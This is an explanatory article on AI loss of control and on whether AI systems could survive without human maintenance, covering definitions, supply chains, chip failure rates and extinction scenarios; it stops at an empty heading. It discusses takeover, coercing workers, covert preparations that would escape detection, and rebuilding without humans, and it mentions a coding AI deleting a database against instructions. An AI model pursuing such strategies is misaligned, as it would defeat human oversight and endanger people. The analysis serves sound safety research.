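# AI Loss of Control and Dependence on Human Maintenance and Coordination

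## What losing control means and why human work matters to it

In AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised versions of this concern in the early days of computing, and lawmakers have recently taken it up. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to report loss-of-control incidents (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025). The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risk.

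An obvious objection to this concern is that AI needs people to keep it running. AI systems run on chips in data centres, which depend on power stations and on factories that make replacement parts, and people build and repair all of these. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how long this will remain true. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute the figure. If all those people stopped working, the AI would eventually stop too, so it is not clear at first sight how anyone could lose control of it.

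Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "losing control" means, and researchers use the phrase for quite different events.

### Definitions

The definition with the broadest international backing comes from the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was advised by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. By the report's definition, people have lost control when at least one general-purpose AI system (one able to do many kinds of task) is running outside anyone's control and getting it back is "either extremely costly or impossible". The first edition referred instead to "no clear path to regaining control", which, as Stix and colleagues pointed out, left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly. The new wording includes those cases.

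Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases an emergency-response scheme on the two halves of that definition. Governments need a plan for regaining control where doing so is extremely costly, but where it is impossible, they can only prevent the situation from arising. The plan is to attack what Gruetzemacher calls survival dependencies: data centres, networks, robots, factories and the power supply. Human work matters to the definition because people can still regain control, though perhaps by terrible means, as long as they can cut off what a system runs on.

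Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: capability, tendency and opportunity. Capability means the system can hide its behaviour from overseers, carry out long plans in complex environments and evade attempts to control it. Tendency means it would actually use those abilities against human control. Someone might instruct it to, or it might be misaligned, meaning disposed to act against the intentions of its developers or users, or against the interests of society. Misalignment can arise from ordinary flaws in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Opportunity depends on how critical the environment is where people deploy the system, what the system can reach from there and what it has permission to do.

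Bengio and colleagues list capabilities that include deception, persuasion and self-copying onto new hardware, though they do not claim the list is complete. None of the listed capabilities involves maintaining hardware. An AI system could therefore meet all three conditions and escape everyone's control while still depending on people to maintain its hardware.

Other definitions are broader. In the EU code, loss of control means humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues observe that by this standard loss of control has arguably happened already, for instance when a coding AI wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Its users regained control without much trouble, so the episode falls well outside the definition in the international report.

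Stix and colleagues responded to this disagreement by proposing three degrees of loss of control. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios in them and kept the 12 concrete enough to estimate the economic damage.

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.
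- Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, though possibly at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. Human extinction is the standard case.

The scale has two axes: severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). But Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so their chart cannot show harm that is severe but brief, or mild but permanent. They also set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain, and none of their outcome categories covers a takeover that people survive. These gaps matter here because an AI that still needs human workers would have a reason to keep them alive.

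Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from a different place. They complain that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is, and they define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal that would come about anyway does not count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Control in this sense needs four things:

- the ability to choose goals and to change them;
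- a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- subordinate parts whose own goals do not pull against the main one.

People can lose any of these without an AI system gaining anything. One of their examples is a court so swamped with AI-generated fake evidence that it can no longer do its job, even though no AI has taken charge of it. On a larger scale, they contrast losing control of an AI with losing control of what people ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food. The drawback of this approach is its breadth. On their account, a heater that cannot keep a room warm in a blizzard has also lost control, and they accept that such losses have "existed for a long time". Much of what they describe is not loss of control in the sense of Bengio and colleagues, but it can still seriously harm people and requires very little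 of the AI.

### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, AI systems work to undermine human control, for example by concealing what they do or by making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people cede control even though no AI system is working against them. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes several ways this could happen. AI decisions may become too fast, complex or opaque for anyone to check. People may trust the system and stop checking, as psychologists have documented with older automation. Companies and governments may delegate more than they would like because their rivals are doing so.

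Loss of control can also vary in speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) surveys the literature and distinguishes a quick, overt takeover from a slow accumulation of weaknesses. An AI system that opposes people could also do so over years.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers active and passive loss of control in a single definition, but most research deals only with the active kind. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter to it and mention the passive kind in a footnote. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues also leave out the passive kind in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). Based on systems available up to mid-2025, they judged the case for active loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the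 quality of the evidence, not a probability. Discussions of loss of control therefore usually involve an adversarial AI, and the objection that AI needs people is also about that kind of AI.

### Four outcomes

Loss of control means that people no longer direct what an AI does, but it doesn't determine what happens to them. The first *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Arguments about AI's dependence on people often conflate four outcomes that require the AI to do different things.

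Human extinction is the most demanding form of losing control, at least for an AI that is to survive it. An AI system that didn't care about its own future would need only a pathogen that killed everyone. To carry on afterwards, it would also have to belong to what Cotra (2026), in her newsletter essay *Self-sufficient AI*, calls a self-sufficient population, meaning AI systems that, with their machines and factories, could keep maintaining and copying themselves if every human died. The work she lists includes repairing power plants, mining quartz and etching chips.

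Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, whether or not people survive. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces through which it tells them what to do. People do the jobs that robots cannot, so the AI needs to control them through persuasion, payment or threats. Lee thinks such a society would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at reasonable cost.

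In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI making a coordinated attempt to seize power. For example, banks might let AI systems decide who gets a loan, firms might let them choose suppliers, and ministries might let them draft budgets, each because the competition does. The systems have to be good and cheap enough to win the work, but they don't need hostile goals, and engineers can go on servicing the data centres throughout. Humans could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", according to an earlier paper by Kulveit and others that Chin and colleagues quote.

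A collapse of services requires the least from AI systems. Gruetzemacher describes AI agents that compete for energy, or for cash in financial markets, so quickly that they exhaust the supply before anyone can step in. The agents need access and speed, but not a plan for what follows or the ability to survive it. The cause may be a malfunction, meaning a harmful failure that does not come from the system pursuing a goal of its own. Stix and colleagues expect malfunctions to occur occasionally even if researchers solve misalignment. Whether such a collapse counts as loss of control under the international definition depends on how hard it is to bring the agents back under control, but people who lose their power supply or savings are harmed either way.

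### The dependence argument

The objection about AI's need for people can now take a more exact form. An essay published by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, makes a narrow version of it. Its target is the picture of an AI that kills everyone in the same second. Such an AI, the essay argues, would doom itself, because it would have killed those who run the grid and make its chips. The broader version, which may be called the dependence argument, holds that AI cannot take lasting control of any kind while it relies on human work. It needs six premises:

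1. AI systems stop working unless someone supplies power, repairs and replacement chips.
2. People do an essential part of that work, and AI-controlled machines cannot do it in their place.
3. People would not go on doing the work for an AI system that had taken control from them.
4. An AI system could not build a replacement workforce without people noticing in time and stopping it.
5. An AI system that seeks lasting control will not destroy what it needs to survive.
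6. People lose control only if an AI system takes it from them.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, any AI that seized control would eventually break down and lose it. Premise 5 adds that an AI with long-term goals would foresee this and so leave people alone. Premise 6 extends the argument from the claim that AI cannot take control to the more comforting claim that people cannot lose it.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems need upkeep. Disagreement over premise 2, that machines cannot replace the people who do this work, is mostly about when it will stop being true. Cotra accepts that it is true today but thinks it will more likely than not stop being true within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it will happen within 20.

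Those who expect AI to work through people reject premise 3. The premise rests on human leverage, the power people hold because others would lose something if they withdrew their work or consent. In her Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. Lee comes close to stating the premise when he says he does not think the people with earpieces would put up with the arrangement. The AI Impacts essay takes a middle position: an AI might enslave or persuade the people with the relevant skills, but this would be much harder than winning over a small, carefully chosen group, because the skills are scattered across the world.

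The AI Impacts essay supports premise 4, which concerns secrecy and resistance, by arguing that an AI would have to practise chipmaking and grid repair before it could rely on its skill at them, and that people would spot such practice more easily than deception about its goals. Opponents raise three objections. First, an AI might manipulate or coerce some people into secretly building what it needs, a possibility that Cotra raises. Second, people might notice what the AI is doing but be unable to stop it. *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could outnumber people and command more resources. Third, people might notice and not want to stop it. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work as soon as they can, because it will be faster and cheaper, in which case the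 replacement workforce would be a commercial product.

The AI Impacts essay concedes that premise 5, on self-preservation, may fail. An AI without long-term goals would have no reason to protect its future, though it would also have less reason to seize resources. The essay adds that some humans commit murder-suicide.

Finally, some people deny premise 6, including researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment and those who worry about accidents. They can accept the rest of the argument, including that AI will need its engineers for decades and that the engineers could walk out, but they do not expect an AI system to do anything that would make the engineers want to leave.

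## The human work that keeps AI systems running

People do essential work for AI at every stage from mining raw materials to running data centres, but stopping some of this work would affect AI systems much sooner than stopping the rest. A data centre shuts down within minutes if it loses its cooling, but can run for years on its existing chips if it loses its supplier of new ones. The dependence argument therefore needs to specify which people AI relies on and how long a system could last without them.

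### Mines, materials and machine tools

Chip production starts with quartz, which miners dig out and refiners turn into very pure silicon. Data centres also need large amounts of copper, steel and other metals. Machines do much of the heavy work, and some large mines use driverless trucks, but people maintain the machines and do the work they cannot. In his debate with Cotra, Lee stressed how scattered this remaining work is. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He thinks that for many such jobs, a robot could do 99% of the work and a person would still have to be there for the last 1%.

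Saville (2026) traces the supply chain of AI data centres back to computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal into parts, and warns that their operators are becoming scarce. The cutting is automatic, but people set up the machines and check the results.

If all this work stopped, a running data centre would not be affected at first, because its daily operation uses up no quartz or copper. The shortage would matter only once something broke and the spare parts had run out. Fuel is the exception, because coal and gas power stations burn what miners and drillers supply and could run short within weeks or sooner.

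### Chip factories

Only a few firms can perform each step of making an advanced chip, and AI Impacts points out that the steps take place in different parts of the world. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading AI chips. *The Silicon Leash*, an essay by the blogger dnhkng, lists ties to humanity that even a superintelligent AI could not design around: the lithography monopoly, factories that cost $20–40 billion each and irreplaceable know-how. The concentration also limits what anyone could achieve by controlling one country. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

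It is hard to say how much of a chip factory runs without people. Lee supposes that machines already do most of the routine tasks, and that people are there largely because the machines sometimes need fixing, including at night. Cotra lists finding out how physically automated TSMC is as a possible research project.

A chip factory without its engineers would probably soon stop making usable chips, but the world's data centres would keep running until their existing chips wore out. They would not need the latest chips as replacements, because a larger number of older chips can stand in for newer ones when answering users' queries, as analysts at Alpine Macro note in Fortune (2025). Losing the most advanced factories would therefore slow the growth of AI long before it threatened the AI already running.

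### Power stations and the grid

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls make the small corrections, while people in control rooms schedule power stations, route electricity around faults and restart the grid after a blackout. Others operate the power stations, deliver fuel and repair lines after storms. AI has made the balancing harder. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes data centres that each draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, with rapid swings in demand that challenge grid stability.

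The 2020 pandemic forced grid operators to plan for missing staff, and they worried most about control rooms, where the few specialists are hard to replace. New York's grid operator had control-room staff live at their workplace so that an infection could not empty the control room. But this precaution covered the loss of a few key people while line crews, fuel suppliers and power-station workers stayed on the job, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone stopped working.

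No large grid has ever run without staff, so any estimate of how long one would last is a guess. Much would depend on the fuel. Coal plants need people to keep the coal moving, gas plants rely on pipelines that themselves need upkeep, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when they lose their connection to the grid. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels could generate electricity for longer, but they might not be able to keep a grid running once the other plants shut down. Days to weeks seems a reasonable guess for most places, though a bad storm could shorten that to hours.

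### Cooling and repair

Nearly all the electricity an AI chip uses becomes heat. Once a rack of servers draws more than about 20–30 kilowatts, which Cruzes says is now common, air alone cannot cool it, and operators use liquid cooling. Software runs the pumps and valves, but people fix leaks, change filters and replace worn pumps. If the cooling fails, the chips shut down automatically to prevent damage.

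Servers also need repairs, and AI already does much of the diagnosis. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz et al., 2026) describes how Google repairs AI machines with more than 100 replaceable parts each. Monitoring software takes a faulty machine out of service and runs hours of tests on it. An AI model then works out which part is faulty and prescribes a repair, which a technician carries out. For a suspect processor, the technician first removes and reinserts it, then replaces it, then replaces the motherboard. The machine goes back for testing after each attempt, and if it fails too many times, expert technicians take over the diagnosis. In a live trial, the system automatically diagnosed 93.9% of cases on machines with Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 83.1% for the hand-written rules it replaced. On one type of machine with Google's own chips, it diagnosed 82.8%.

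Software can also recover from some faults without any repair. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In another study, on 256 chips, restarts could resolve 73%. For the rest, automation mostly works around broken machines, and people repair them. For example, *SIGMA*, a 2025 report, describes a cluster of roughly 2,000 AI chips. Automated detection, isolation and recovery helped raise the share of available chips from 86.3% to 98.3% in about five months, but repairs still had to wait for the outside firm that serviced the chips.

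The strangest faults take the most human effort to diagnose. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 interruptions to a Meta training job in which numerical errors were involved, including chips that silently gave wrong answers. Engineers traced the interruptions to seven machines and took from several hours to several days to find the causes.

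### How fast AI chips fail

The best-known chip failure rate, about 9% a year, comes from a single training run in 2024. Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, and Data Center Dynamics counted 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in their memory over 54 days. Those 220 faults equal 1.3% of the number of chips. Tom's Hardware scaled this up to a year to get the 9% figure, which many others have since repeated.

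However, the number of interruptions differs from the number of dead chips, because a restart clears some faults and one bad chip can cause several interruptions. Interruption rates also change as engineers learn. On a later Meta job with about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day from all causes, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 run, assuming eight chips to a server. Faults in the chips' computing circuits had fallen from the most common cause to the fourth most common, partly because Meta had become quicker to isolate faulty chips.

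Other evidence on how long AI hardware lasts is mixed. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the supplier. But Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* uses data from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, where more than 95% of the best-cooled graphics chips survived three years. Goedecke also traces the claim that heavily used AI chips last three years at most to an anonymous investor's post quoting an unnamed Google engineer. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* repeats that claim. Companies do often replace chips after a few years, but usually because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. An AI system that mainly aimed to keep running could continue using the old ones.

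Frequent failures in giant clusters are a serious problem for training AI models but can matter less for running them. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 chips. During training, the chips work in lockstep, so one fault can halt them all. A finished model can run as many separate copies, each on one machine or a small group of machines, and a broken machine then stops only the copy using it.

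### A data centre that nobody could enter

In Project Natick, Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a nitrogen-filled capsule and left it on the seabed off Scotland for two years, until 2020, with nobody able to reach them. TechRadar reported that only eight failed, and Microsoft put the failure rate at one-eighth of that on land. The team suspected this was mainly because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and nobody was inside to bump into the equipment. If they are right, some of the repair work in ordinary data centres fixes damage that people cause.

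Microsoft's Project Natick offers some support for the idea that computers could run for years without hands-on maintenance, but it tested only the server room. People on shore still ran the power supply, and the servers gave off far less heat than today's AI servers. Microsoft later ended the project.

A newer undersea data centre, off Shanghai, began operating in May 2026. Its designers sank the servers out of technicians' reach but kept the power equipment on a platform above the water, where technicians could get to it. This greatly reduced the cost of maintenance, according to Caixin Global (2026). The data centre draws power from an offshore wind farm, the onshore grid and backup diesel generators.

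### Networks

Inside data centres, network connections fail much less often than chips. According to Alibaba figures quoted in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), each month 0.057% of links between servers and switches fail and 0.051% of the switches suffer a critical error or crash. Both rates are below 1% a year.

Long-distance networks need more work outside the data centre. Lee mentions the people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. Specialised ships repair cables on the seabed. Software automatically reroutes traffic around a break, so a neglected network would lose capacity before it split. A data centre that lost its outside connections could keep computing, but an AI system running there could no longer coordinate with copies elsewhere or direct anyone outside the building.

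### Which layer gives out first

Suppose all human work stopped and 9% of the remaining chips failed each year. The share still working after t years would be 0.91^t, which is 62% after five years and half after a little over seven. But if the grid failed in the second week and nothing replaced it, every surviving chip would be useless from then on.

The result for chips depends heavily on the failure rate, as the following table shows, assuming that each rate stays constant and nobody repairs anything.

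| Evidence | Failure rate | Still working after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Project Natick servers (TechRadar) | 8 of 855 in two years | 98% |
| Titan's best-cooled chips (Goedecke) | 5% in three years | 92% |
| Llama 3 training run (Tom's Hardware) | 9% a year | 62% |
| IBM, low end (*ReviveMoE*) | 2% a month | 30% |
| IBM, high end (*ReviveMoE*) | 5% a month | 5% |

A constant failure rate is a simplification. Chips wear out with age, which would make the later years worse than the table suggests. But failures are also concentrated in a few bad machines, which would drop out early and leave more reliable machines running. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 63 servers in which three accounted for more than half of the times operators or software kept a machine out of a training job.

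Even in the worst row, some chips would keep running for years, whereas the grid might last only weeks. When every layer is necessary, the system lasts only as long as the layer that fails first. If the grid would last two weeks, the cooling a year and the chips seven years, the AI would stop running after two weeks.

With solar panels and batteries on site, the power might last for years, and cooling would become the limit. Spare pumps, or running the chips at a fraction of their capacity, could make the cooling last longer. Such a site would support far less computing than the AI industry has now. Whether an AI could use that time to rebuild what it had lost is a separate question, for the scenario in which humanity is gone.

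Records from one supercomputer also suggest that chips are not the weakest point. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 graphics chips, from January 2022 to May 2024. The chips produced many errors, and some needed a manual reset, but none of the eight system-wide outages came from chip errors. Three involved networks, two involved the file system, two involved maintenance, and one involved a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

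The most urgent human work is not necessarily the hardest to replace. An AI system could stop running within days or weeks if grid crews walked out, but if the world's chipmakers walked out, it might have five years or more to find other people or machines to do their work.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Chipmaking is hard to replace largely because it depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced workers have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings one machine needs to avoid a certain problem. AI Impacts adds that engineers pass on such knowledge through apprenticeship and that other organisations have found it difficult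 to copy.

Cotra replies that AI developers will already have trained their systems on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. Cotra also argues that AI systems may become so good at learning that they can manage without this training. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Google's repair system offers some support for the first reply. Wen and colleagues trained it partly on records of technicians' repairs and whether the machines then passed their tests. When machines with Nvidia's H200 chips became generally available, the system was 72% accurate on them, rising to 94% four months later. An earlier version, which could not carry over lessons from older machines, scored 52% and 75% at the same points. So AI can learn a good deal of skilled workers' judgement from records of their work, and some of it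 transfers to new equipment. But the system also learned from faults that experts had labelled by hand, which takes many months for each type of machine, and it only has to choose among standard repairs, while running a chip factory involves far more.

Lee also questioned the profit motive for replacing a factory's workers. It would save their wages, but he was not sure it would make the factory much faster. Cotra answered that the larger gain would come from building more factories, since TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects, and Lee agreed that people would push for this. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the harder problem that there is less incentive to train AI on each of the many obscure products further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps, so her first reply depends on progress in robotics.

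Her second reply requires an AI system to learn from experiments much faster than human engineers do. The people left behind in Lee's thought experiment can also read textbooks and run experiments, and he still thinks they might need decades. Some experiments are slow no matter who runs them. For example, a batch of advanced chips spends months in the factory before anyone can test the finished product. Running many experiments at once would help, but only if the AI already had plenty of working equipment.

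### How many people AI needs

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, but nobody has mapped the work properly. She wants a detailed account of the machines, power plants and human bodies that AI production requires, and of how many people could "drop dead today without affecting the AIs".

Government input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses them to work out how quickly an economy could reproduce its own machines and buildings once it no longer needed human labour. Economists could use the same tables to trace the jobs behind chips and data centres, but the tables could not show which individual jobs are indispensable because they only cover whole industries.

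The number of people needed also depends on what the AI has to keep doing. Supporting today's AI industry, with its constant supply of new chips, takes the mines, the factories and everyone who supplies them. Keeping a smaller set of existing chips running for five years would take far fewer people, just enough to run a regional power supply, maintain the cooling and replace broken parts from a stock of spares. Nobody has estimated that smaller number either. Lee doubts that even a heavily automated AI society could get by with only thousands of people, because the remaining jobs would be spread across the world. Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether the number is a million or a thousand, because an AI that needed only thousands or hundreds of people might be able to coerce or win over enough of them.

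## Whether destroying humanity would also destroy the AI

An AI that killed everyone would kill the people who run its power stations and make its chips. If it depends on those people, it has a selfish reason to spare them, and extinction is much less likely than some people have warned. The strength of this argument depends on how long an AI could keep running without people, what it could rebuild in that time, and whether it cares about surviving.

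### The suicide argument

An AI Impacts essay responds to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which everyone dies in the same second. It argues that both sides of a conflict can lose. It estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years, so even an AI whose power somehow stayed on would soon need replacements from an industry whose engineers were all dead. The essay concludes that murdering all humans would be suicide for an AI with long-term goals.

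A clever enough AI might work out how to do the jobs humans had done. AI Impacts accepts this, but points out that an AI that had never tried would be risking its entire future on untested skills. Better robots would reduce this risk but not remove it, just as people with capable hands still need a long time to learn a trade.

Practising first would expose the AI to discovery. AI Impacts also warns people against helping it practise, and calls it obviously dangerous to ask an AI to show that it can recreate itself, for instance by designing self-replicating space probes.

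A reader objects in a comment under the essay that it never treats the problem as one the AI would try to solve, and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". The reader lists none, but an AI could stockpile spare parts, arrange for a few data centres to have their own power supply, or switch off most of its computers in an orderly way to save the rest. None of these replaces the chip industry. But they could give the AI time, and it would only have to learn to make chips before its existing ones ran out, which is a much easier test than the one AI Impacts sets.

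These preparations would also be harder to recognise than a secret chip factory, because companies make them for ordinary reasons. For example, Amazon bought a data centre next to a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. An AI that recommended more sites like it would be giving sensible business advice.

### Whether an AI could finish the job

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team defined extinction as the death of every human. It hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. The team then tried to disprove this using three kinds of catastrophe.

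- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would most likely survive.
- **Pathogens.** The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would therefore have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.
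- **Geoengineering**, meaning deliberate interference with the climate. Speeding up ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but mass production of much more potent greenhouse gases could. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis, though it adds that AI's part in it is unclear.

Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard but cannot be ruled out. That seems fair, but the original hypothesis held for only one of the three catastrophes. It remained undecided for another and may have failed for the third.

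The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), lists four things an AI would need in any of these scenarios:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. the ability to work with key physical systems that computers control;
3. a way to keep itself running when nobody is left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion or deception to win people's help and escape their notice.

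Vermeer says that an AI would fail unless it had all four. He notes that developers have already seen some capacity for scheming and deception in their systems, so the last requirement is not purely hypothetical. As robots spread, an AI may more easily gain the ability to act in the physical world. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving a hostile AI. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) cites the latest international safety report's view that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, but also notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

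The third requirement resembles the suicide argument, in which AI Impacts expects an AI to hold back because it foresees its own end. The RAND team instead expects an AI that tried to destroy humanity to stop working partway through, because the infrastructure it runs on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. Isolated survivors would then be safe from it. This obstacle applies even to an AI that does not mind dying, as long as it wants to finish destroying humanity.

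However, an AI would need less to wipe out humanity than to keep running afterwards. To hunt down survivors for two years, it would need electricity, working chips, and robots or human helpers for that long, but not mines or chip factories. Cotra told Lee that self-sufficiency seems necessary for AI systems to carry out a full extinction. That is probably right for an AI that wants to survive afterwards, but too strict for one that only needs to outlast its victims.

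Parts of the RAND study also suggest that an AI might not need to outlast its human maintainers to cause extinction. According to The Sociable, the team's three minimum capabilities for the geoengineering scenario did not include surviving without maintainers. The gases would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, whatever happened to the AI. The team also noted that a small population left after a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could follow even if nobody pursued the survivors. These points are hard to reconcile with the claim that an AI lacking any one of the four abilities would fail.

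### Rebuilding from salvage

People who write about AI risk disagree about how long an AI could keep running without humans. Defenders of the rebuilding scenario imagine that everyone on Earth has died and only one AI remains. It is as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, runs on one chip connected to a solar panel, and remotely operates two robots. The robots could search for other usable chips and panels so that the AI could run more copies of itself, and they could build more robots from scrap for the copies to operate. The AI would need many years to make new chips, but it would have that time because no people would be left to interfere.

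The defenders point out that solar panels last about 30 years and that graphics chips can last for decades if someone keeps them clean and cool. An AI that couldn't buy more would presumably take very good care of them. Students have built crude, remotely operated robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. These robots lack proper fingers, but good engineers can make impressive mechanical hands from widely available parts.

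Sceptics answer that all this equipment comes from modern industry and depends on it. They expect robots and chips to fail within weeks or months without supply chains, and the power to fail sooner, with grids collapsing within days and no electricity after two weeks at most. An AI that had to restore the power first would have no time to learn how to make chips.

One sceptic had predicted that the AI would last no more than two weeks, assuming that it drew its power from the grid. On learning that the solar panels worked independently, the sceptic agreed that an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. Many household solar systems switch off when the grid fails, but a resourceful electrician could get round that with car batteries and ordinary parts, and presumably so could an AI with working hands.

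The collapse of the grid would probably stop most of the world's AI within weeks, but that does not settle whether a small remnant could survive. The remaining dispute is mostly about facts.

#### How much computing a capable AI needs

The rebuilding scenario assumes that one or a few chips can run an AI as capable as a brilliant person. If so, power is a modest problem. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. A typical rooftop panel produces about 400 watts in full sun but only around 70 averaged over day and night, so running one H100 continuously would take about ten panels and some batteries, which a large house has room for.

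If the AI needed 10,000 chips working together, it would need about 100,000 solar panels, roughly as many as in a 40-megawatt solar farm. Many solar farms are larger. But the AI would also have to maintain a whole power station and data centre, including cooling, cables and switches, and two robots could not keep up. A more efficient AI would need less equipment, so progress in efficiency weakens the suicide argument even if robots don't improve.

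#### Whether robots can make more robots than they lose

The salvage scenario depends on the number of robots growing. If each robot builds an average of 1.5 working robots before it breaks beyond repair, two robots become about 115 after ten generations. If the average is 0.8, the robots soon die out. A robot made from car parts is likely to be clumsier than the one that built it, and the work also wears out the builder. Some people in the debate think this loss of precision would stop the process early.

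Two robots would be especially vulnerable, because one fall or flood could disable both. A thousand robots, which a single factory might hold, would have a much better chance, since they could repair each other and share the work. In his debate with Cotra, Lee argues that frequent breakdowns would make ordinary humanoid robots uneconomical, but that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could use machines that broke down every week and "just constantly repair or replace them". He was describing a much smaller task than running a modern economy. Rebuilding would begin as a small task of this kind but would grow.

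#### Whether the salvaged chips last until the AI can make new ones

At the often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year, a stock of a million chips would shrink to a thousand in about 73 years. At 5% a month, the highest rate reported for AI hardware, the same decline would take about 11 years. Chips in storage would probably last longer than chips in use.

Those periods have to cover the whole recovery of chipmaking, which might take even people decades if Lee is right about how much of the knowledge is unwritten. One sceptic guessed that an AI without modern industry would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, because easily mined resources have become scarcer and it would have so little computing power. No ordinary stock of chips would last that long in use. But the sceptic gave no calculation to support the guess, and ruined cities would contain a lot of refined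 metal.

People who think an AI could rebuild industry without humans reply that it could use a much simpler industry than ours. Today's chipmakers print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light because it is fast enough to make chips cheaply. Electron beams can draw patterns just as fine, using machines that are far easier to build, but they work too slowly for any company to mass-produce chips with them. An AI with no competitors or customers could fill enormous warehouses with these slow machines. It might also accept older, cruder chips. This is a good reason not to treat the present supply chain as the minimum an AI would need. But the AI would still have to build thousands of machines, refine very pure materials and learn by trial and error how to use them, and nobody has worked out how long that would take.

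#### What remains when the rebuilding starts

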